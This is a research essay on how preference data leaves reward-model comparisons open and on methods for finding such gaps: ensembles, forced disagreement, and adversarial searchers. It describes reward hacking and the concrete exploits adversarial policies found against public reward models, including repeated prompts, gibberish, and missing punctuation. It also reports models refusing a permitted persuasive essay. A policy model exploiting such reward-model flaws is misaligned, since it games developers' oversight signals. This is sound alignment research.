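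They tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. The training data contained only lower-case letters. Half of one test set was capitals, and half of the other was near-copies of letters that the classifier had already got wrong. The simplified version trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and declined to classify anything that looked clearly like a test input. It kept both errors and unnecessary refusals low on both test sets. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides what to decline without seeing the test inputs, also did well on the capitals but got every near-copy wrong.

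### Too many open comparisons, or too few

We can apply Rejectron to the running example, where the data determines only that a + b = 1. If h has weights (0.5, 0.5), a model with weights (1001, −1000) agrees with h on every recorded pair. For nearly all other pairs, that model's ranking depends only on whether the difference in accuracy is larger than the difference in length, so it contradicts h on about half of the new pairs. A model with weights (−1000, 1001) contradicts h on nearly all the rest. After two rounds, almost the only pairs left are those in which accuracy and length differ by equal amounts, as in the recorded data. With larger weights, the search could remove all the others. Rejectron still meets its guarantee about errors, but it does so by ranking hardly any new pairs.

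This happens because the full Rashomon set ranks a pair unanimously only if its feature difference is parallel to (1, 1). A developer can settle more pairs by restricting the weights, or by training an ensemble that covers only part of the set. Suppose that the intended weights are (2, −1), and that the developer tests pairs of answers from the reference policy, where accuracy and length vary independently. All the models in this table satisfy a + b = 1:

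| Models compared | Pairs on which all agree | Share of those that they rank wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0% | – |
| Both weights between −1 and 2 | 20% | 0% |
| Neither weight negative | 50% | 30% |
| An ensemble with a between −0.1 and 0.1 | 94% | 65% |

The second row includes the intended weights, so the guarantee holds. The third row relies on the assumption that people never dislike accuracy or length for its own sake, which is plausible but false here. Under that assumption, the models agree on half of the pairs, but nearly a third of those shared answers are wrong.

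The last row shows what a developer might get if pretraining had biased every member similarly toward length, so that all the weights were close to (0, 1). The members agree on nearly everything, including ranking a long inaccurate answer above an equally unusual short accurate one. Requiring the whole ensemble to agree therefore gains the developer nothing, since a single model with weights (0, 1) would also rank 65% of pairs wrongly.

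### What the spread of an ensemble measures

The ensemble fails because its members make the same mistake. For any pair of answers, the gap in score that member i predicts has three parts:

predicted gap = true gap + shared error + own error of member i

The shared error is the average error of all the models that the training process could produce. Each member's own error is the rest of its error, so own errors average zero across all those possible models. The true gap and the shared error are the same for every member, so the variance between members' predictions depends only on their own errors.

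If one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter than another, intended weights of (2, −1) give a true gap of 3 points in its favour. Five models with values of a evenly spaced from −0.1 to 0.1 predict gaps from −1.2 to −0.8, with an average of −1. The models therefore share an error of −4, and their individual deviations from it have a standard deviation of 0.14. The mean squared error is 16.02, of which the variance between models accounts for 0.02.

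Even a small spread on a new pair suggests that the data constrains the gap less there, because all five models give a gap of exactly 1 on the recorded pairs. A developer could notice this by comparing gaps rather than rankings. But the spread doesn't show how large the error is, and there would be no spread at all if pretraining had given every model the same starting value of a − b.

*Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025), a position paper, demonstrates the same failure with a neural ensemble on artificial data. Regularisation, which discourages complicated functions, kept the members from learning the true function in one region. They all made a similar error there, so their predictions differed little. The ensemble also counted the error as noise in the data, although that region had almost none. If reward models behave the same way, a developer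 might mistake a shared error for disagreement among annotators.

Disagreement between ensemble members may shrink further as models grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement within ensembles of image classifiers and other networks collapses as the networks get larger. He suggests that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones inside it. If each ensemble member is an average of 100 independent parts, the standard deviation between members is a tenth of that between the parts, but averaging does not reduce any error the parts share. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by extracting different sub-models from a single large network. This could reveal errors that differ between sub-models, but not an error they all share.

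Two other papers are more encouraging about ensembles. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that ensembles capture the part of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could reduce, that comes from randomness in training, and that this part appears to be most of it. The paper takes a frequentist approach, which measures how results would vary over repeated samples from the same source. In the running example, every such sample would contain only pairs in which accuracy and length rise together, so this variation would not include the error that matters most.

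*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides a language model's avoidable loss into a part visible as disagreement between ensemble members and an invisible part. Across many open models, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%. The invisible part shrinks faster, so it makes up a smaller share of the avoidable loss as models grow. This result and Kirsch's can both be right, because disagreement can fall while its share of the avoidable loss rises.

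This is the best evidence that disagreement may become more informative with scale. But it comes from predicting text, where researchers can measure the total loss by checking predictions against the text that follows. Nobody has such a check for the preferences a dataset leaves out, so it is unclear whether the trend extends to open comparisons.

### Models that come to agree

Independently trained models often agree more than their accuracy would suggest. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, explain this with an identity for any two models that predict numbers:

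average squared difference between the models = 2 × (error of the first + error of the second − 2 × error of their average)

If two models disagree, averaging their predictions must reduce the mean squared error. A network twice the size can contain both models and compute their average, so if doubling a network's size hardly improves it, averaging can't help much either, and the two models must nearly agree. The theorem limits their average squared difference to four times the improvement from doubling. For instance, if doubling would lower the error by 0.001, two networks that are each the best of their size differ by at most about 0.06 in root mean square.

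This argument does not require the models to be accurate. Eaton and colleagues state that "high accuracy is not needed for high agreement", and illustrate it with a method that combines k models drawn at random from a large pool, in which nearly all are useless and a very few are perfect. Until k is large enough to make finding a perfect model likely, adding models barely improves the result. Two developers who independently use this method with a smaller k will therefore produce inaccurate models that agree closely.

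The theorem may help explain a finding by Gorecki and Hardt, who compared 50 large language models in 2025 and found far more agreement than random errors would produce. Error usually falls along a flattening curve as models grow, so the theorem predicts that agreement will keep rising with size. A developer in 2026 should therefore expect reward models of the same kind to agree on most familiar pairs, whether or not their shared ranking reflects intended values.

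The theorem applies to agreement on inputs from the same source as the training data. In the running example, it would cover the recorded pairs but not a pair with a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one. If large reward models also agree on pairs like that, something other than the comparisons has made them agree, such as similar pretraining or a training method that favours similar solutions. That influence may lead the models toward what people want, since pretraining text contains a lot of information about it, but the agreement itself is not evidence that it does.

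### When the intended reward is not in the set

The unanimity guarantee fails if the intended reward isn't in the set. The class of models may lack a feature that people care about, or the restriction on the weights may be false, as in the third row of the table. The annotators may also have made systematic mistakes, such as choosing longer answers because they couldn't check accuracy. The intended reward then doesn't fit their choices, so it isn't in the set, however flexible the class is. If the members of the set agreed, they would correctly predict the annotators' choices, but those choices would not be what the developer intended.

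One response is to widen the set by adding features or increasing the tolerance. A wider set is more likely to include the intended reward, but it also leaves more comparisons open. Another response is to look for signs that no model fits. In KWIK learning without noise, the set becomes empty once the data contradicts every hypothesis, which shows that the hypothesis class was wrong. With noisy preferences, a developer could look for pairs whose repeated judgements no model predicts well. That can expose a missing feature, but not a mistake that annotators make consistently, because a reward model can fit consistent mistakes perfectly.

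### No new information from old comparisons

When there is unanimity, a finite dataset can seem to provide more information than it contains, since it yields reliable answers about cases that nobody labelled. A sceptic could object that extrapolation can't create information, because no method can distinguish two rewards that would have produced the same comparisons.

The unanimity rule is consistent with this, because it gives no answer for any pair that such rewards rank differently. The data and the choice of model class already imply the answers it does give.

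Adding the unanimous answers to the training data therefore doesn't help a developer settle the open comparisons. Every member of the set already agrees with those answers, so they eliminate no member. Doing the same with a small ensemble is harmful. The ensemble near (0, 1) would label the long inaccurate answer as preferred, which would add its members' shared error to the preference dataset. Models trained on that label would then agree on the error, and the data would appear to support them.

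### Near ties

Disagreement between models is sometimes only weak evidence of missing data. If people are equally happy with two answers, a set with any tolerance will usually contain models that rank them in opposite orders, no matter how many comparisons are collected. When the models' predictions are all close to 50%, the pair is such a tie, though this doesn't show whether the annotators were indifferent or divided.

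### Wind before brains

A method that found every open comparison might still be useless because most of them are trivial. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a system trained on examples of happy people, labelled as good, and of people suffering pointlessly, labelled as bad. The examples don't show whether a human-shaped machine that imitates happiness would also be good, or whether wind and elevation matter. The system could spend weeks asking about wind and elevation, and its programmers would lose interest before it asked whether brains are necessary.

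A developer could tell the system to assume that any feature missing from the data has no value. This assumption would be correct for wind, but it would also make the system indifferent between people and machines without brains. Ignoring trivial questions is also unsafe. If the learned reward happens to give elevation some weight, a system that maximises that reward may move everyone up a mountain.

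Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or looking for a simple criterion that picks out the important ambiguities. He also suggests that a system with a good enough model of its operators could work out that they care more about brains than breezes, though designing it to use that knowledge correctly would be difficult.

Pretrained language models already contain a lot of this kind of knowledge, so reward models built on them are unlikely to disagree much about wind. This keeps the list of questions short. But the same mechanism put all the members of the ensemble near (0, 1). Pretraining can remove an important question from the list as easily as a trivial one, and the members' agreement looks the same in both cases.

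One simple criterion is how far the best policy would move depending on which member is used. By the formula for that policy, a weight of w on an independent, normally distributed feature shifts the feature's average by w/β standard deviations, as with length in the running example. Suppose that β is 0.2, and that the members' weights range from −0.02 to 0.02 for semicolons and from −1 to 1 for length. The choice of member then changes the average number of semicolons by at most 0.2 standard deviations but the average length by up to 10, so the developer should ask about length first. But if every member had given length the same wrong weight, this criterion would rank length last.

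## Searching for disagreement before the policy is trained

Ordinary retraining shows only the disagreements that random seeds happen to produce. In the running example, every model that starts near (0, 0) ends near (0.5, 0.5), so an ensemble of such models gives no hint that length might count against an answer. A developer can search for open comparisons more deliberately, in at least these ways:

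| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Train models to disagree | Labelled data, and unlabelled cases of the kind expected later | Models that fit the labels but differ on the unlabelled cases |
| Train a searcher | Two reward models and a list of prompts | Answers that one reward model scores high and the other scores low |
| Write dilemmas | A list of values and several finished language models | Prompts that the models answer in conflicting ways |

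### Training models to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could go by the animal or by the background and fit the labels perfectly either way. Their method, DivDis, tries to learn both rules. It trains one network with several heads, which are small output layers on top of a shared body. Besides the labelled data, it uses unlabelled data of the kind the classifier will meet later, which might include a cow in a desert. Training minimises

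loss = error + λ₁ × dependence + λ₂ × imbalance

- **Error** is the heads' ordinary loss on the labelled data, so every head has to fit the labels.
- **Dependence** is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, or how much one head's prediction reveals about another's.
- **Imbalance** is the distance between each head's mix of labels on the unlabelled data and an expected mix. It stops a head from giving every unlabelled case the same label.

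The loss penalises dependence between heads rather than simply rewarding contradiction, because one head could contradict another everywhere by copying it and reversing the result, which would reveal no new rule. A reversed copy has as much mutual information with the original as an exact copy.

For a reward model, the unlabelled cases would be new pairs of answers. Suppose accuracy and length vary independently in these pairs. Heads with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on accuracy and length both fit the recorded pairs, but they agree on exactly half of the new ones, so one head's ranking doesn't help predict the other's. Two heads with weights near (0.5, 0.5) would agree on nearly all the new pairs and incur a large penalty.

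The second stage of DivDis chooses one head. The developer sorts the unlabelled cases by how much the heads disagree, has people label the few at the top, and keeps the head that gets the most right. If the intended weights are (2, −1), one noise-free label is enough in this example, because whenever the two heads disagree, one answer is more accurate, the other is longer, and the more accurate one has the higher intended reward. The accuracy head then ranks 85% of new pairs correctly, compared with 35% for the length head. In the other 15%, one answer is slightly more accurate and much longer. Both heads wrongly rank that answer higher, so choosing between them can't correct the mistake.

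The main experiments used photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background:

| Method (two models or heads) | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, then choosing the better member | 36.0% |
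| DivDis | 82.4% |

The middle row shows that choosing among the members helps little unless they differ in the right way. On a small artificial task with three features that fitted the labels equally well, independently trained models all used a roughly equal mix of the three, while the DivDis heads relied on different features. On a large medical dataset, DivDis classified tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital with 90.4% accuracy, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as usual.

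### How forced disagreement fails

The loss has many solutions. In the running example, heads with weights (2, −1) and (⅓, ⅔) also fit the recorded pairs and make independent predictions, so the loss doesn't determine whether DivDis finds these or (1, 0) and (0, 1). *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves a much stronger result for models flexible enough to label the new cases in any way. For 1,000 unlabelled cases, its theorem gives a set of 1,999 models such that any two agree on at most half of the cases and each is right on at most half. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't guarantee a useful model, so something else, such as pretraining, has to favour sensible ones.

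In their experiments, replacing the best choice of network design and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no choice was best on both datasets. Going from two models to five didn't help, and DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads. The researchers assumed that somebody could always identify the best model afterwards, so these losses come entirely from the search.

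The unlabelled data matters just as much. Benoit and colleagues compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method described in *Agree to Disagree* that trains each new model to contradict the earlier ones on the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the misleading feature was unrelated to the right label in that data, and D-BAT worked best when the feature always pointed to the wrong label. Each method lost up to 30 points outside its best setting.

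The running example suggests why. Suppose the first model has weights (0, 1), annotators care only about accuracy, and the two features vary independently in the new pairs. The only weights that fit the data and make predictions independent of the first model's are (1, 0), which are correct. Maximum contradiction instead leads towards weights like (1001, −1000), which rank a quarter of the pairs wrongly. A developer can't tell in advance which method suits the data, because that depends on the missing labels.

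For policy training, the most relevant unlabelled cases are the answers that the trained policy will write, which don't exist yet. Answers from the reference policy are available, but training can move the policy's answers far from these, as in the earlier example where length changed by five standard deviations.

Later methods try to relax these requirements. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) also addresses complete correlations, but encourages models to disagree on only some of the unlabelled inputs. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) aims to reduce the large amount of computation needed to train models to disagree on extra data.

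### A hundred heads on a reward model

The closest test on reward models is in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) added 100 heads to an existing reward model with 2 billion parameters and trained them on UltraFeedback, without forcing them to disagree. Each head's output includes that of a random network that stays fixed during training. In the running example, this would be like giving each head its own starting value of a − b.

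Their method, HyRe, then weights the heads by how well they predict a few new labels. A head's weight is proportional to exp(−number of mistakes), so a head with three more mistakes than another gets 5% of its weight. On RewardBench, a public benchmark, the results were as follows:

| How the heads are combined | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original reward model, without the heads | 88.4% |
| Equal weights | 87.1% |
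| Weights from 1 label for each type of task | 86.5% |
| Weights from 5 labels | 88.5% |
| Weights from 10 labels | 89.7% |
| Best weights in hindsight, using the test answers | 93.1% |

The last row shows that the heads contained useful differences that averaging discards and ten labels only partly recover. But the heads covered a limited range. When the researchers weighted them to match Anthropic's harmlessness data, accuracy on that data rose from 51% to 58%, while a reward model trained directly on such data reached 73%. On four image and text datasets where the source of the data changed, HyRe did no better than equal weights. The researchers suspect that the heads could not produce the right behaviour. Random variation can therefore uncover some open questions, but a developer can't assume it uncovers all of them.

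### Training a policy to find disagreement

A searcher can write the cases that nobody has collected. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the searcher is a language model that reinforcement learning trains to write answers on which two reward models disagree. The method, Adv-RM, aims to make reward models more robust to reward hacking, not to map what a dataset leaves open, but it has to find open comparisons to do so. For a reward model R₁ under attack and a second reward model R₂, the searcher maximises

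R₁(x, y) − λ × R₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x)

where T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary answers to the prompt. Answers below that threshold always earn less than answers above it. Both reward models' scores are first rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. A value well above 1 steers the searcher away from answers that both models score well. For example, if the two models score one answer at 4 and 2 and another at 1 and −0.9, a searcher with λ at 1 earns 2 points for the first and 1.9 for the second, so the answer that both models score well earns more. With λ at 10, the first earns −16 and the second earns 10. When the researchers weighted the models equally, the share of successful attacks fell from 93% to 16%, and without the threshold it fell to zero.

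A filter keeps an answer only if R₁ scores it above the threshold and its weighted difference is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. Each answer that passes becomes the rejected answer in a new preference pair, and an ordinary answer that R₁ scores above average becomes the chosen one. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference dataset, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it too. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

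Their synthetic experiment comes closest to comparing members of a Rashomon set. As in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model, here with 70 billion parameters, labelled the pairs in place of annotators. The researchers then trained two smaller reward models on the same labels, with different seeds for the order of the data. Even this difference was enough for the searcher to find, for at least 93% of prompts, an answer that R₁ scored above average and the labelling model scored at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. A policy trained for too long against R₁ alone produced such an answer for at most 3% of prompts, so ordinary overoptimisation is a slow way to discover what a reward model gets badly wrong.

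The same experiment tested whether disagreement is a sign of low quality. The correlation between disagreement and the labelling model's score was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from the searcher. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that large disagreements are informative and small ones mostly aren't, so subtracting disagreement from the reward throughout policy training may just add noise. This fits the earlier finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that subtracting the standard deviation usually worked no better than averaging. But the searcher selects answers that R₂ scores low, so the stronger correlation doesn't show that large disagreements arising in other ways would be equally informative.

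### What the added pairs achieved

With the new reward models, policy training could run for up to three times as many steps without reward hacking. It was also more stable than training on an ensemble's average score or on the average minus the standard deviation. The best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main gain was that when the developer stopped training mattered less. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%.

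The cost was about three times that of ordinary training:

| Step | Processor-hours, ordinary | Processor-hours, Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 32 | 96 |
| Searchers | 0 | 384 |
| Final policy | 192 | 192 |
| Total | 224 | 672 |

Adding well over 1,000 pairs from the search made the final policy worse, probably because the searcher's answers resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

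In the experiments on real preference data, language models judged whether the policies had improved, and such judges can be fooled. The synthetic experiment avoids this problem because the labelling model defines quality. That experiment also showed less reward hacking.

### The shortcut in the labels

Nobody looks at the found answers before Adv-RM labels them as worse. The researchers justify this with a separate test, in which the searcher attacked three leading public reward models and four people compared the found answers with ordinary ones:

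| Reward model attacked | Found answer worse, according to people | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 82% |

With 50 answers per model, the human figures are uncertain by several percentage points. They suggest the automatic label would be wrong, or at least unsupported, for up to a fifth of the answers. The human raters also judged attacks on these public models, not the pairs the researchers added to their own training data.

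The kind of answer matters more than the percentage. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger Nemotron to answers without punctuation. Hardly anyone wants the first two, so the label is reliable for them. When the disagreement concerns something people might reasonably want, the label can be the opposite of what it should be.

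The running example contains such a case. Let R₁ have weights (0.7, 0.3) and R₂ have weights (0.3, 0.7), let the average answer score 0, and let the intended weights be (2, −1):

| Model under attack | Example of a found answer (accuracy, length) | Score from R₁ | Score from R₂ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | (2, −4) | 0.2 | −2.2 | 8 |
| R₂ | (−4, 2) | −2.2 | 0.2 | −10 |

The two attacks look alike in the models' scores, and Adv-RM would label the answer found in either one as worse. That label is correct for the second attack's long, inaccurate answer but wrong for the first attack's short, accurate one, which is far better than average. Retraining on a thousand pairs with that mistake would push the weights towards length. A new search would then find fewer such short answers, so the failure of later attacks doesn't show that the labels were right. If people labelled the answers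 instead, each label would be evidence about a question that the original comparisons left open.

When correctness can be checked, disagreement doesn't have to stand in for the truth. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator alters a correct reasoning step to make it wrong, and the reward model has to detect the error. The generator's reward depends on whether the altered step is actually wrong, but no such check exists for whether an explanation should be shorter.

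*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives further evidence that adversarial training helps. It combined several forms of adversarial training to produce reward models, then used them to train policies with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. These policies stayed closer to the reference policy than those trained on ordinary reward models, and their answers did better when judged by a language model. Stronger adversarial training gave no significant improvement over a medium amount.

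### What the searcher can't find

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad answer if all the reward models score it high. Training also steers the searcher away from these shared errors, because with λ at 10, an answer that both models overrate by one point adds 1 − 10 = −9 points to the searcher's reward. If all members of an ensemble have weights close to (0, 1), none would give a long inaccurate answer the low score that the searcher needs.

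Using a second model with a different training history should help, and the attacks on public reward models did so. For example, a Nemotron model served as R₂ in the attack on Skywork. When the researchers tested the resulting answers on the other public models, few of the attacks on Skywork worked, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. The search had mostly found errors peculiar to one model. But two reward models trained on different data can disagree even when each dataset settles the question, so this kind of search reveals errors more reliably than it reveals gaps in either dataset.

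### Dilemmas for finished models

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues searched for prompts instead of answers (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, 2025). They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, they had language models write a request that made it hard to satisfy both values. One request is about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Further versions of each request lean towards one value or the other, which makes a bland answer harder to give. This produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios.

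Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all current in 2025, answered every scenario. For each of the two values in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers from strongly opposed (0) to strongly in favour (6), then matched each model's answer to a point on this scale. The disagreement score is the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the twelve models, and a score of 1.5 or more counted as high. Six models at 2 and six at 5 would score exactly 1.5, while one model at 6 and eleven at 3 would score about 0.8.

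In more than 220,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000, most of the models diverged strongly. The researchers then asked whether such divergence points to problems in a developer's written intentions. Five of the models came from OpenAI. Three language models judged whether each of their answers complied with OpenAI's published specification, the Model Spec, and the majority decided:

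| Scenarios (1,000 in each sample) | All five answers comply | All five have a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

As expected, varied answers are less likely to all comply. If the specification gave a clear instruction, though, a wide range of answers should include at least one that followed it. Yet joint violations (last column), where every answer broke the specification, were about 5 times as common under high disagreement as in random scenarios. In a finer breakdown, they rose from 0.7% where the OpenAI models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. When the researchers read the scenarios, they found principles that contradict each other. For instance, answering a risky but possibly legitimate question breaks a safety rule, while refusing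 breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

The judges are the weakest part of this evidence. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge saw no problem in a science curriculum that left out evolution at a parent's request, because nothing in it was false. Another judged the omission itself inaccurate. If a single judge's objection is enough to count as a violation, joint violations in the most divided scenarios rise from 9.7% to 49.4%. Zhang and colleagues treat the judges' disagreements as further evidence that the specification is ambiguous. That is plausible, but the disagreements also mean that nobody has a firm count of the violations.

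Searching only for disagreement can also miss problems that the models share. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers read the specification as requiring models to present any point on a spectrum of opinion, so by their reading all five violated it in the same way.

### Why twelve models are not a Rashomon set

These twelve models differ in size, age, pretraining text, preference data and written principles, and nobody has shown that they fit any common dataset about equally well, as the members of a Rashomon set must. When Claude 4 Opus's answer favors cheaper rural internet and GPT-4.1's emphasizes profit, each developer's data may have determined its model's answer, in opposite directions. OpenAI's five models share a specification but may not share a preference dataset. In a summary of their paper, Zhang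 and colleagues say that gaps in the specification can't be assumed to be the only cause of the differences, because pretraining and alignment procedures may also contribute. They add that taking the values from Claude's conversations and scoring the answers mostly with Claude models may bias the results.

The scenarios can still supply unfamiliar pairs for measuring a reward model's ambiguity. Roughly 44,000 high-disagreement scenarios remain after removing near-duplicates, and pairing the twelve answers within each gives about 2.9 million pairs. A developer could score these pairs with several reward models that fit its own comparisons equally well. If those models ranked a pair in opposite orders, the developer's dataset would leave that pair's order open.

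The joint violations also show where two written principles conflict, which means the developer hasn't yet decided what it wants. No reward model can show this. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that annotators and training algorithms then have to choose between the principles, which gives them a lot of discretion over how answers are ranked. A preference dataset may settle the conflict firmly, but it records the annotators' choice rather than the developer's.

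### Later work on value conflicts

In a follow-up on the Alignment Forum, Tim tested whether the models' choices in these dilemmas are consistent. The test treated each scenario as a contest between two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each language model's choices, with an extra term for requests that lean towards one value. The resulting ranking of values predicted 88% of held-out contests for Grok 4 and 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. So when Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagree, it is often for a stable reason. For o4-mini, either the ranking doesn't capture how its priorities depend on context, or its choices are closer to arbitrary.

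The rankings also had some predictive power in longer conversations, though the test covered only 20 pairs of values and four models. They were little help in predicting refusals, since rewording borderline requests to appeal to the values a model ranked highest generally didn't make it more likely to comply. Training may instil something like fixed rules about refusal that override these preferences.

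The format of a question also affects which values a model favors. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, by Liu, Ghate and colleagues, describes a system that writes dilemmas for any list of values and aims for scenarios on which models strongly disagree. It presents each dilemma either as a multiple-choice question or as a conversation with a simulated user. The models gave more weight to being helpful in conversation than in multiple choice. A developer who wants to know where policies will diverge therefore has to let the models write full answers, even though multiple choice is much easier to score.

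## Settling the open questions that a search finds

Suppose a search finds the open comparison in the running example, between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one. If annotators can judge such pairs, the developer should usually ask them. If they can't, the developer can train the policy to rely less on the disputed scores. If the annotators want different things, somebody has to decide what the policy should do.

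### Asking for labels

The recorded pairs give a + b = 1 but leave a − b free, and more pairs of the same kind would not change that. Annotators then judge 50 new pairs, in each of which one answer is a unit more accurate and a unit shorter than the other, and they choose the more accurate answer 36 times. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a − b = log(36/14), or about 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.6. The weight on length, b, is therefore between about −0.3 and 0.3. With β at 0.2, training would change mean length by between −1.4 and +1.7 standard deviations. Before the new labels, nothing limited this change. At Lambert's price of one to ten dollars per human judgement, the 50 labels cost between $50 and $500.

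How precisely b can be estimated depends on which pairs annotators judge. Fifty judgements of equally accurate answers that differ by one unit of length would give b to within about 0.55, compared with 0.3 for the pairs above. The pairs above give a more precise estimate because their gap is a − b, which equals 1 − 2b, so it changes by twice as much as b does. Pairs on which annotators nearly always agree are less useful for measuring the size of the gap. If the intended weights were (2, −1), annotators would choose the accurate answer 95% of the time, and 50 judgements would show the sign of the gap clearly but give its size, 3, only to within about 1.3.

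Fifty labels are enough here because the model has only two weights. A neural reward model might need more, because it could memorise fifty without changing how it scores similar answers. Adv-RM, for example, added about 1,000 pairs at a time. The annotators also have to be able to check accuracy. If they can't, the new labels will show which answers they choose but leave open what they value.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* automates the choice of comparisons. Thirty open models answer each of about 60,000 prompts. A small ensemble predicts each answer's score and the uncertainty of that score, and the system uses these predictions to pick two answers for labelling. A language model acts as the annotator, scoring both answers from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The ensemble learns from the result before the next batch.

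The researchers compared several rules for picking the pair. They used each resulting dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The gains are on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model:

| How the two answers were picked | Gain, policy | Gain, reward model |
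|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that both look strong (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best and worst, after judging all 30 (MaxMin) | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always a large Qwen model over a tiny one, with no judging (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Probably best against probably worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

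Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either of the paper's own methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did better than policies trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 chosen comparisons to do as well as with the full original dataset. The methods reduce the number of labels needed but not the computing, since all 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

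InfoMax, the rule closest to asking about open comparisons, produced worse policies than random choice. Its reward models scored 0.019 above those from random choice, just under the 0.02 that the researchers treat as significant. They attribute the other rules' success to large gaps in quality, which provide a clearer training signal.

Uncertain pairs can still be worth labelling. Suppose two models have weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). DeltaUCB would select a long, accurate answer and a short, inaccurate one, because both models agree that the gap between them is large. The label would add no information about a − b. InfoMax would select a short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one, which is the comparison the developer needs. The benchmarks measure general quality on familiar kinds of task, so they favour rules that reinforce what most comparisons already suggest. A developer who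 wants both general quality and answers to the open questions could spend most of the labelling budget on pairs with large gaps and reserve a few hundred labels for the open comparisons that would change the policy most.

### Reconciling two models

Once labels exist for the disputed cases, there is a procedure for using them to bring two models together. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, consider two models that each predict the probability of an outcome, such as rain tomorrow or a patient's death within a year. For reward models, the outcome is that an annotator prefers the first answer in a pair to the second. Their algorithm, Reconcile, works as follows:

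1. Find the cases on which the two predictions differ by more than a tolerance ε. If these make up less than a share α of all cases, stop.
2. Split them into a group where the first model predicts the higher probability and a group where the second does.
3. In each group, compare the average outcome in the labelled data with each model's average prediction.
4. Pick the model and group for which the size of the group times the squared error of that average is largest.
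5. Shift that model's predictions in that group so that they are right on average, and go back to step 1.

In the running example, the model with weights (0.7, 0.3) gives the short accurate answer a 60% chance of winning, and the model with weights (0.3, 0.7) gives it a 40% chance. Suppose annotators choose it 73% of the time, and ε is 10 percentage points. The second model is further off, so Reconcile raises its prediction to 73%. The two models still differ by 13 points, which is more than ε, so the next round raises the first model's prediction to 73%.

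The proof that this always works is short. Within one group, the two average predictions differ by at least ε, so the true average can't be within ε/2 of both. At least one model is therefore measurably wrong there. Shifting its predictions lowers its mean squared error by the group's size times the square of the mistake, which is at least αε²/16 even after rounding. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must end, and it ends only when the models nearly agree. Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one can be improved. Earlier researchers searched only within a fixed class, such as linear classifiers, so they found disagreeing models that couldn't be improved within that class. A corrected model may lie outside it.

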